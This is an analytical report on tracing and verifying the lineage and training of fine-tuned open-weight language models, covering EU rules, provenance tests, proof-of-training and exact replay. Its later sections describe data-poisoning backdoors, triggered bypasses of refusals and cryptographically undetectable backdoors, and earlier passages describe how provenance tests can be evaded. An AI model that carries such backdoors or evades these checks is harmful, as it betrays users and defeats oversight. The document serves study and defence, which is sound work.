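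Merging and distillation fit the rule badly. Averaging two models takes almost no computing, but a provider checking whether a merged model reaches the systemic-risk threshold has to include the computing that trained the parent models. The guidelines are less clear about whether a second parent counts towards the one-third test. For distillation, a provider checking the same threshold has to count the computing that generated any unpublished training data but can ignore the computing that trained the model that generated it.

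#### Why the threshold is so high

The European Commission wants to spare most developers paperwork. In its guidelines, it also says that it expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly and use a lot of new data, which justifies the duties. It says it uses a fraction for fairness, because training a large model on a given dataset takes more computing than training a small one, so a fixed limit would treat them differently. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify, describes the rule as mainly forward-looking and says it may change.

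These reasons are sensible. A company can do the calculation before it starts training, and a student who fine-tunes a model for a thesis doesn't need legal advice. But the amount of computing used to modify a model can be a poor guide to how much the model changed.

Hacker and Holweg make this objection in detail in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They point out that fine-tuning on very little data can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model starts behaving badly in ways its training examples didn't cover. They also imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. Nobody has to assess the resulting model, because the original provider didn't make the change and the organisation is far below the threshold.

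Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add what they call consequence scanning, a structured review of what could go wrong because of the modification. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or if the review revealed major risks. This rule would cover the hate-speech model but exempt most companies that fine-tune on their own manuals. Its weakness is that modifiers would carry out the review themselves, and careless modifiers are the least likely to do it well.

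Regulators could instead measure the change in behaviour directly. In a study for the Commission's research centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the abilities of the original and modified models, or their answers to the same questions. They treat computing and data as cheaper proxies, but researchers would first have to test how these relate to behaviour. They don't specify how large a difference should make a model count as new, and doubt anyone will soon be able to predict how a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model. The modifier would therefore have to pay for the training and the tests before learning whether it was a provider.

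#### Who updates the documentation

Below the threshold, there may be no one whose job is to update the documentation. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider stays responsible, even though it didn't make the change. The modifier has no duty to tell the provider anything. A provider of a commercial model can require reports in its contract, but Orrick warns that similar terms in an open-source licence could make the provider lose its exemption, because the licence must let people modify the model freely.

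It is also uncertain whether a company's successive modifications count together toward the threshold. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case they do. Larkfield would need 50,000 rounds of fine-tuning like its first to reach the threshold, so the question matters mainly to companies that keep training a model on a large scale.

Larkfield might still become a provider by putting its own name on the model. Orrick finds support for this in the EU's general guidance on product rules, and Hacker and Holweg argue for it by analogy with the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The Commission's guidelines on modifiers don't mention branding as a test, and only the Court of Justice can settle this. If the argument succeeded, it would cover Larkfield-Chat, which carries the company's name. Hacker and Holweg think modifiers could easily avoid this by choosing an invented name that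 doesn't identify them.

### What records are good for

An honest record is useful even if nobody can prove every entry. It mainly helps people deal with faults, follow licences and work out who is responsible.

#### Recalls and vulnerability notices

The developer of a faulty open-weight model can do little more than take down the official download and warn people, whereas a carmaker can find the owners of a faulty car and repair it. There may be millions of copies of the model by the time the developer acts. Casper and colleagues note that gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

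Records help warnings about a model reach more of the people who need them. Suppose researchers find that Alder-8B writes insecure code when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and its developer publishes a notice with the model's hash, 3f9a…. Larkfield's record contains that hash, and Corley's record links to Larkfield's. Software could compare the notice with every record a company holds and flag both derivatives within minutes. Without records, Corley might never learn that its claims model comes from Alder-8B.

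Corley would learn from the match that its model may have the fault. Fine-tuning could have weakened the fault, left it unchanged or made it worse, so Corley would still have to test for it. That is much less work than testing for every fault reported in any model.

#### Licence compliance

A modifier can check its obligations only if it knows which models it built on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* gives some idea of how often licence terms may get lost. Of about 320,000 pairs of a parent model and its fine-tuned child, 15% (roughly 48,000) had different licences, and the changes were mostly from restrictive licences towards permissive ones.

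The Gemma licence in the study, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence agreement. When uploaders of derivatives changed that label, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such condition. Some of these uploaders may have had permission, and the study did not examine legal rights, only labels. But a company that trusts an Apache label could unknowingly break the terms of a model two steps earlier in the chain of derivatives. If each record included the parent's hash and licence, a program could flag every licence change for a person to review.

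#### Responsibility

When a model causes harm, a record helps investigators find where the problem began. Suppose Corley-Claims tells a customer to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. An investigator with the exact files of all three models can ask each one the same question. If only Corley-Claims gives the dangerous answer, Corley's fine-tuning is the most likely cause. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the base model for this reason. They suggest that its developer test it in general conditions and that the modifier test the new version for its intended use.

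The comparison won't always show which company is responsible for a weakness. A weakness in Alder-8B might appear only after fine-tuning, in which case both companies contributed to it. The investigator also needs the right versions of the files, which the hashes can confirm, and someone must have kept those files.

Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may have to compensate people harmed by a defect. Corley would then want a complete record from Larkfield, to show which faults it inherited, but would have less incentive to keep a complete record of its own changes. Corley's signature would stop it from denying that it had released the model. But if Corley had left the training on poisonings out of its record, the investigator would need other evidence to discover the omission.

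## Checking claims about a model's ancestry and training

Corley's signatures stay valid even if its record omits a parent model or a training step. To catch the omission, someone has to find traces of the missing parent or step in the finished model, or check the training itself. A missing parent is much easier to detect than a missing training step, because a fine-tuned model usually still strongly resembles the model it started from.

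### Comparing weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which compute numbers from the layer's inputs and pass them on. Their order doesn't affect the model's behaviour, so swapping units 1 and 500 along with all their connections leaves its answers exactly the same.

The order of the units is still useful for comparing two models. Training starts from random weights, so if two developers train separately, unit 1 in one model is no more likely to resemble unit 1 in the other than to resemble unit 500. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's finished weights and changes them only a little, so unit 1 in the child still resembles unit 1 in the parent.

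Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test. To find out whether Larkfield-Chat shares an origin with Alder-8B, a checker would:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, comparing each unit with the one in the same position.
2. Shuffle Alder-8B's hidden units at random, which gives a copy that behaves identically.
3. Measure the similarity between the shuffled copy and Larkfield-Chat.
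4. Repeat this until there are 99 shuffled copies.
5. Rank the true similarity among all 100 values.

If the models were unrelated, the true similarity would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it would come first one time in a hundred. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme from unrelated models, is (1 + *b*)/(99 + 1), where *b* is the number of shuffled copies with a similarity at least as high as the true one. *p* is 0.01 if there are no such copies and 0.43 if there are 42, in which case the checker has no evidence of a link. When Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with four of its derivatives, each pair had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 copies. The p-values for four unrelated models were between 0.26 and 0.98.

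The shuffled copies provide the baseline that the accusation against Huawei lacked. The reported correlation would be strong evidence of a shared origin if 99 shuffled copies all scored far lower.

A p-value of 0.01 is too weak for a wide search. A checker who compared Alder-8B with 1.86 million unrelated models would expect about 18,600 false matches. Making more shuffled copies would lower the smallest possible p-value, but each copy takes computing time. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster method, which pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and tests whether the pairs reproduce the original order. Combining the results from all 32 layers gives p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for related models.

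They ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the Llama 7B architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the derivatives, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's original amount. The faster test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, is related to Llama 2 70B. To check for false alarms, the team trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the tests did not identify them as related.

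### What weight tests miss

Anyone who knows about the shuffling test can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no compute and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The basic test also requires both models to have the same architecture.

A more robust version of the test works on the many modern models in which each hidden unit multiplies two values, computed from two separate sets of weights. The checker matches the units of the two models twice, once with each set. If the models are related, the two matchings agree, and shuffling the units doesn't hide the relationship because it moves both sets together. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. Its scores for related pairs were practically zero. It still worked when the researchers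 replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch. It also identified the layers Meta had probably kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it cut that model down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

A positive result shows that two models share an origin, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third. Corley-Claims would test positive against Birch-Legal even if Corley had never used that model, because both descend from Alder-8B. Showing that Corley made an undisclosed merge would require more specific evidence. If Corley averaged two models, someone with the files for both and for the merged model can solve for Birch-Legal's share in each layer and check whether the same value fits every layer. Fine-tuning after the merge would make the fit less exact. Nex-AGI's finding about Rio 3.5 Open was evidence of this more specific kind.

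Weight tests can't detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one learned from the other's answers. The tests therefore can't confirm the Rio city government's later claim that it had distilled its intended model from a stronger one, or show which model wrote Corley's insurance documents.

Heavy compression can also make a model's ancestry harder to detect. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (October 2026) compared several measures on Llama 2 7B and its derivatives. Direct similarity between weights fell for some heavily fine-tuned models and almost disappeared after pruning, which removes parts of the network. Scores from the paper's own method stayed close to 1 for every fine-tuned model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports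 that its test also became much less accurate on language models as pruning increased. Someone who prunes a model to hide its origin may also damage it.

### Testing a model through its answers

Cursor's customers could not examine Composer 2's weights, because the company offered the model only as part of its product. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposes a test for such cases that needs only answers from the suspect model, not its weights. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspect, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, and compares the first token each produces. The prompts avoid obvious continuations, since nearly every model would complete "The capital of France is" the same way.

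Suppose Corley offers its model only as an online service, and the model's first token matches Alder-8B's on 420 of 1,000 prompts. The closest control matches on 300. If the true rates were equal, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2 percentage points. The actual gap is 12 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The checker repeats the comparison for every control, using stricter cut-offs because there are several comparisons, and concludes that Corley used Alder-8B only if the two models' match rate exceeds every control's by enough to pass the cut-off.

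Controls are necessary because raw similarity can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that some unrelated models' predictions were closer to Llama 2's than those of CodeLlama, which is derived from Llama 2.

Nikolić and colleagues tried their test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct. When the checker already suspected a particular parent, nearly all positive results were correct.

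On the larger and more varied of two collections, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives found from 56% to 77%, but the share of identifications that were correct fell from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, the test starts to pick up small similarities that come from overlapping training data. A poor set of controls lowers accuracy much more than extra prompts do. With only four controls chosen at random, fewer than 10% of identifications on that collection were correct, because a medical or coding model looks suspiciously similar to others of its kind when all the controls are general-purpose.

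Extensive fine-tuning and changes of architecture also weaken the test. The researchers assumed that the suspect model's developer wasn't trying to evade detection. A company that knew the method could alter its model's answers just enough to hide the resemblance. With these error rates, a positive result is a good reason to ask a company about its base model, but suing on that evidence alone would be risky.

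Later methods ask for different kinds of access:

| Method | What the checker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling test | Both models' weights | Shuffled units or a different architecture |
| Matching the units twice | Both models' weights | No exact guarantee; can't separate parents from cousins |
| Nikolić and colleagues' test | Answers from the suspect, the possible parent and controls | Heavy fine-tuning, poor controls, deliberate masking |
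| *Stemma* (2026) | The parent's token probabilities and the suspect's text | Assumes nobody is trying to evade it |
| *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) | The parent's training data and the suspect's text | Needs a great deal of text or the training of extra models |
| *KinGuard* (2026) | A fingerprint planted before release | Useless for models released without one |

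The method that relies on training data gives exact p-values even without access to the suspect model's weights. Outsiders can run it only if the developer has published the data, but a developer that keeps its data secret can still use it to detect copies of its model.

A fingerprint is a secret response that a developer trains into its own model to recognise copies later. In *KinGuard*'s experiments, two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning completely erased one older kind of fingerprint, and merging the model with others quickly erased two. The paper's own fingerprint survived nearly every merge, but its inventors ran that test themselves.

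### Proving how a developer trained a model

An ancestry test can support Larkfield's claim that it started from Alder-8B but gives no information about the 50,000 safety-training examples. Researchers have proposed several ways for a developer to prove what it did during training.

| Method | What the developer records | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, settings, and which examples each step used | Repeats selected stretches of training and accepts results that are close enough |
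| Proof-of-training-data | Much the same, with a random seed fixed in advance | Tests whether each checkpoint has recently learned the data listed for it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hashes of the data and weights, and a cryptographic proof that connects them | Runs a short verification program |
| Attested training | A report signed by the processor, with hashes of the code, data and weights | Checks the signature and compares the hashes |
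| Exact replay | Data, code, checkpoints and a hash of the model's state after every step | Repeats steps and accepts only identical results |

#### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presents a method designed mainly for ownership disputes, in which two parties claim to have trained the same model. The real owner can produce checkpoints from the whole run. The checker finds the largest changes between consecutive checkpoints, where a forgery is most likely to show, and repeats the training for those stretches. A stretch passes if the result is within a set distance of the recorded checkpoint.

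Storage is the main cost for the developer. A checkpoint of Alder-8B is 16 gigabytes, so 800 of them would take up about 13 terabytes. The checker pays for the computing needed to repeat the selected stretches and must see the data used in them. The developer can keep its dataset private until the check by publishing only hashes of the data, which prevent the developer from substituting other data later.

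Larkfield's proof would have to start with a proof for Alder-8B. Otherwise someone could take a stolen model, train it for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random initialization. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust, and it becomes less reliable with each added proof. If an honest proof passes 95% of the time, a chain of three passes about 86% of the time.

The method's weakness is that the checker has to tolerate small differences, because the same training step gives slightly different results on different processors. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that a passing result therefore shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible, and other checkpoints might pass too. Attackers have exploited this by choosing starting weights close to the finished model, or by inventing training examples that push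 the weights the way they want. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites later research that found "systemic vulnerabilities" in the approach, which may not be fixable until researchers understand training better.

The method is also poorly suited to this purpose because it is aimed at a different kind of cheat. It aims to make a forgery take at least as much work as real training, which would stop a thief from easily claiming someone else's model. But a developer hiding 5,000 examples has already trained its model and may be willing to do more work to cover them up.

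#### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, try to catch this second kind of cheating. The developer gives the checker a full transcript, including the data, code and checkpoints. The checker then relies on the fact that a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, an advantage that fades as training goes on.

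Memorisation is measured as the model's average error on text it has never seen minus its error on the passage in question. If those errors are 3.0 and 2.8, memorisation is 0.2. If the developer really used the data, this figure should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it.

The checker can also estimate an upper limit on the share of the listed data that the developer skipped. It first finds the jump size that only 10% of unseen passages fall below. If the developer had used none of the listed passages, about 10% of them would fall below it too. If only 4% do, the developer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40%, of them, and possibly none.

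To prevent the attacks on proof-of-learning, the developer has to commit in advance to a random seed that sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer then can't choose either to suit a false transcript.

These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computing used in training. Choi and colleagues tested them on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They don't claim the method is provably secure, and they expect it to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few places. A checker can't test for memorisation of a passage it has never been given. To notice an added passage, it would have to repeat the stretch of training that used it, and repeating more than a few stretches would take too much computing. The developer also has to trust the checker with its data and weights.

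#### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, anyone could check a claim about how a model was trained without seeing the data or trusting the developer or a chip maker. The developer publishes a hash of its data, a hash of the weights, and a proof that running a particular training program on that data produces those weights. The proof is quick to verify, though verifiers still have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it.

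A cryptographic proof of training would suit developers who can't publish their data for copyright or privacy reasons. However, the developer would have to convert every arithmetic operation in training into a form the proof system can handle, which Zingg and colleagues consider too computationally demanding to be practical. Three years earlier, Choi and colleagues rejected related cryptographic methods as impractically slow. Readers would also need some other way to find out what the hidden data contained.

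#### Attested training

Some processors have a protected area in which even the machine's owner can't secretly alter a running program. When a training program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of its code and signs the hash with a manufacturer-certified key. The program then adds hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. If the developer changes the code or swaps the data, the reported hashes no longer match those of the original code and data.

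Checking a report takes little work, but the public can check it fully only if the data, code and weights are all available to compare with the hashes. A developer that keeps its data private could still let an auditor confirm that the data matches the report.

With attested training, users have to trust the manufacturer and the security of its hardware instead of the developer's word about what ran. An attacker who can extract a signing key or tamper with the hardware's protected area could produce a false report. Zingg and colleagues note that researchers have so far shown that attested training works only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits. This may soon change, since newer graphics processors also have protected areas.

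### Why an exact replay is hard

The simplest way to prove a claim about how a model was trained would be to repeat the training and get the same model. On ordinary systems this doesn't work, because the order in which numbers are added can vary between runs, which changes the rounding errors.

If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but a graphics processor splits each long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips split it differently, so the same sum can give slightly different results.

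Many training programs have a "deterministic" mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same kind of machine. An auditor rerunning an honest developer's training on a different type of processor would still get a mismatch. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* was an early demonstration that developers can overcome this. Its method reproduced training and fine-tuning exactly on three types of NVIDIA processor, for models with 23 million and 117 million parameters.

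### Gensyn's Open-1B

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released a much larger demonstration. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens of public text and code. Anyone can repeat any step of its pretraining on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit with the published one.

Gensyn's software, RepOps, makes every processor add numbers in the same fixed order. It also removes other differences between chips. For instance, some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's graphics processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes all the others do the same. A single random seed determines the order of the training text, regardless of how many processors share the work.

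The training ran on 48 NVIDIA H100 processors. To audit a step, a single machine does the work of each processor in turn, combines the results in the original order and updates the weights. It then hashes the outcome and compares it with the hash that Gensyn published for that step. A single wrong bit would produce a mismatch, so a forger can't hide changes within an allowed margin of error.

#### What it cost

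Donaghy and colleagues report that reproducible training takes about five times as long as optimised training, excluding the time spent hashing the model after every step. With hashing on, as in the actual run, the system processed about 169,000 tokens a second, while the optimised version processed 1.14 million, about 6.7 times as many. The company expects to eliminate most of the hashing time in later versions.

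Because of this cost, Gensyn could afford to train Open-1B on only a tenth of the tokens used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model from the Allen Institute. Open-1B performed worse as a result, averaging 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B scored 31.9. Training Olmo 3 cost about $2.75 million at market rates, so a fivefold increase would bring the cost to nearly $14 million, assuming the overhead stays the same at that scale.

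Open-1B is also much smaller than the models people worry about. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/26 of the EU's usual threshold for a general-purpose model. The developer of Alder-8B would have to replay almost 190 times as much computation.

#### Who still has to be trusted

Gensyn has a commercial interest in the result. *Verde* describes its plan for a market in which people rent out their computers for AI training, and buyers would need a way to verify work done by strangers. This interest doesn't weaken the evidence much, since anyone can run the audit. A more practical concern is that RepOps is proprietary, according to Donaghy and colleagues, so an auditor who can't inspect it has to trust that it performs the right calculations.

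An audit also starts from the published dataset. Gensyn assembled it from four public collections and relied largely on the filtering their makers had already done. Replaying the training shows that the model learned only from this text, but it does not show that the text is free of planted material.

### How many steps an auditor has to check

For most of the run, each step covered about 4.7 million tokens. At that rate, 400 billion tokens would take roughly 85,000 steps. The run took 80,957, mainly because Gensyn doubled the number of tokens per step for the last tenth of training.

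In Gensyn's tests on a single machine, an H100 reached about 5,300 tokens a second. At that speed, one H100 would need 15 minutes to replay a step, about nine days to check 1% of the steps, and almost two and a half years to replay the whole run. An ordinary laptop would need far longer.

Suppose Gensyn had secretly used different data in one step. Every later step would still pass, because each starts from the state the previous step produced. An auditor who checks a random 1% of the steps has a 1% chance of picking the false one. With *f* false steps scattered through the run, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.99ᶠ.

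| False steps | One auditor checks 1% | 100 auditors each check a random 1% | 100 auditors divide up all the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | More than 99.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 63% | More than 99.9% | 100% |

Checking a sample of training steps is a good way to catch a developer who cheated throughout the run, but it is likely to miss one who cheated in a single step. One step can be enough to plant a backdoor, because it holds thousands of documents and only a few need to be poisoned.

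Gensyn divides the audit of a training run among many people. If a hundred auditors each check 1% of the steps, chosen at random, about 37% of the run will go unchecked. They can cover all of it by coordinating, but then each has to trust the others' reports. A developer could sign up fake auditors to approve the steps it wants to hide, though anyone who doubts a step can repeat it and get an unambiguous answer.

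Auditors may have to do more work than the table implies. Gensyn published full checkpoints only every 100 steps, so checking a step in between presumably means replaying the ones before it, back to the last checkpoint. It would therefore make sense to check whole blocks of 100 steps, but a developer who put all its false steps in one block would then face the same 1% risk of being caught by a single auditor as if it had falsified only one step.

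### Whether fine-tuning is easier to prove

Gensyn's Open-1B release covers only pretraining, so auditors can verify how the model learned to predict text but have no safety training to check. Attested training already works for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore be the stage developers could most easily prove, even though it is the one they have to disclose least about.

An auditor could probably check claims about supervised fine-tuning by replaying it. Larkfield's fine-tuning took only a 150,000th of the computing used to pretrain Alder-8B. Even at Open-1B's low efficiency, a replay would take only about 27 H100-hours. One auditor could repeat every step, so it wouldn't need to sample steps or trust other auditors. The extra cost to Larkfield would be small, and it could show the auditor its examples privately if it didn't want to publish them.

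An exact replay would also settle the claim about lineage. It would start from a file with Alder-8B's hash and end with a file that has Larkfield-Chat's, which would show directly that one came from the other. No statistical test can show this directly. If Corley replayed its own fine-tuning for an auditor and left out the 3,000 examples about poisonings, the final hash would not match the released model. A replay can therefore show whether a list of training data includes everything the developer used, which Shen and colleagues found very hard to determine. It can do so only for the stage that the auditor replays, so it would not reveal anything hidden in Alder-8B.

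Reinforcement learning and preference training are harder to check by replay, because the model often generates its own answers and another model may score them. An exact replay would have to reproduce every randomly chosen token in those answers and every score, which is impossible if the scoring model is a closed service whose owner later changes it. The developer could instead save the answers and scores and let an auditor replay only the updates to the weights. That would show that the saved records produced the model, but not that the records are genuine. Neither Open-1B nor the earlier replay experiments covered this kind of training.

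The developer also has to plan for a proof before training starts. Larkfield can't exactly replay a run that used ordinary software, so it would have to fine-tune Alder-8B again and release the new version. That is affordable at this scale, but few developers have a reason to do it while no customer or regulator asks for a proof.

### Proof that a step happened and proof that it worked

Suppose Larkfield does all this, and an auditor confirms that it trained the model on exactly the 50,000 examples it disclosed. The examples could still be bad, as some were in the source dataset that the Apertus team had to clean up. A developer that used that dataset unchanged could also have proved exactly what it trained on. The audit supports Larkfield's claim about how it trained the model, but someone has to run the model to test the 98% refusal rate.

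The proof also would not make safeguards more durable, because further fine-tuning can undo them even if an auditor has verified the training behind them. The proof covers only the file with the published hash, so it does not apply to altered versions of the model.

Proof of how a model was trained adds little to what is known about its ordinary behaviour, because anyone with the weights can test that directly. It is more useful when testing would be unreliable or impossible. If a developer reports that it removed material on biological weapons before pretraining, a low score on a biology test could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or only that the testers failed to elicit it. A verified training run would show that the model learned only from the filtered data, but someone would still have to examine that data to see how well the filter had worked.

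## Hidden behaviour that full disclosure can miss

Suppose the developer of Alder-8B publishes its data, code and weights, and auditors replay every training step and get exactly the same weights. The model could still do something harmful that nobody has found. Gensyn's Open-1B comes close to this level of transparency for pretraining, and Donaghy and colleagues say that the final hash of such a run "definitively proves" that the training went as declared. But that proof covers only what went into the model, and people have to find out separately what the model learned from it.

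### How few poisoned documents are enough

Anyone who can get text into a training corpus can try to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

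Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through each corpus to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The models wrote normally without the trigger.

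The team also resumed training Pythia, a fully open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Both behaviours are mild, and the team chose them because researchers can measure them during pretraining, before a model learns to follow instructions. More complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in a particular setting, might need more documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. When they continued training Pythia on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

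In a fine-tuning experiment on more serious behaviour, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data. Larkfield's 98% refusal rate could therefore be accurate even if its model had such a backdoor.

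Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for Alder-8B, whose corpus is almost 60 times as large as the largest in the study. They would make up about one in 36 million of the corpus's tokens. If the corpus averages 1,000 tokens per document, an auditor who read a million randomly chosen documents would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250.

Reading works much better for fine-tuning data. If 250 of Larkfield's 50,000 safety examples were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. An example that answers a bomb-making question instead of refusing it would also stand out.

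This can happen even when the developer is honest. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. A developer could therefore unknowingly collect poisoned text, publish it in full and prove that the model was trained on it.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

An auditor who can't find the poisoned documents might examine the weights instead. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some simple networks can contain backdoors that no feasible examination of the weights would detect.

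"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers a service that tells them which few digits to change in an application to get it approved. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and sees nothing wrong.

A backdoor is "undetectable" here if no examiner with a realistic amount of computing power can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably more often than by guessing, when the model they are given is equally likely to be either. Under black-box undetectability, the examiner can only query the model. White-box undetectability is stronger because it must hold even when the examiner also has the weights and the training data, as anyone would with a fully open model.

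Goldwasser and colleagues achieve black-box undetectability for any model by adding a component that checks digital signatures. The backdoor activates only on an input with a valid signature, which requires a secret key to produce. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find a single input on which the altered model differs from the original, even with access to the weights. Someone who studied the weights might still notice the extra component, because this design does not conceal it.

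The white-box result concerns a network with one hidden layer. The training algorithm fills that layer with random numbers and never changes them, so only the output layer learns. A dishonest trainer follows the algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Distinguishing these numbers from ordinary random ones requires solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe no efficient method for finding such vectors exists, and they have built encryption systems on that belief.

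#### Whether proof of training would help

The trainer plants this backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, so a proof that it ran the right program on the right data does not rule the backdoor out. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. Open-1B computes its random numbers from a seed with a fixed formula, which should leave a developer very little opportunity to insert a secret pattern.

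Zingg and colleagues suggest a similar precaution for data. The developer would publish a hash of its dataset, then use random numbers from a public source to choose which documents to use and in what order. An attacker who couldn't control the selection might have to plant more poisoned documents, which would make them easier to find.

These measures help most when the client chooses the data and the algorithm and the trainer only supplies computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it much harder to protect a client who also relies on the trainer's expertise. Users of open-weight models do rely on it, because the developer chooses the training data.

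#### How far the theorem reaches language models

The white-box theorem does not cover language models. Training changes all of a language model's layers many times, which could destroy a pattern hidden in the starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that much training. The backdoor also works through tiny changes to a classifier's numerical inputs, which is quite different from steering a model that writes text.

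Draguns and colleagues came closer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes how they built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They wanted a backdoor that an examiner can't trigger even with full access to the weights. Replaying the training would expose this method, because no honest training run would produce the edited weights.

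### Whether the 2026 lattice results weaken the theorem

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an AI model, that solves certain lattice problems much faster than earlier methods as the problems grow. It exploits the algebraic structure that cryptographers build into some lattices to make encryption more efficient. The white-box backdoor uses lattices in general, which need not have this structure.

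The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reviewed the findings in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). According to the panel, Anthropic reported no improved attack, quantum or classical, on the mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. Other results in the same release strengthened the theoretical case for those systems. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) similarly describes the generic lattice problems as "apparently still standing".

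Even structured lattices are safe from the algorithm for now. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the speed-up applies only to structures far larger than those in current standards. CIRG expects the attack to improve, so it could still break problems that are safe today.

The theorem's assumption therefore still holds as far as anyone knows, and the evidence for it is slightly better than before. Even if it failed, auditors of language models would gain little. The signature-based backdoor works with almost any signature scheme, and Goldwasser and colleagues have another white-box design that rests on a problem unrelated to lattices. Poisoned documents stay hidden because nobody knows what to look for, not because of cryptography.

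### Traits that pass through unrelated-looking data

Some training data can change a model's behaviour even though no single example looks suspicious. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then used them to fine-tune a "student" that started from the same base model. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

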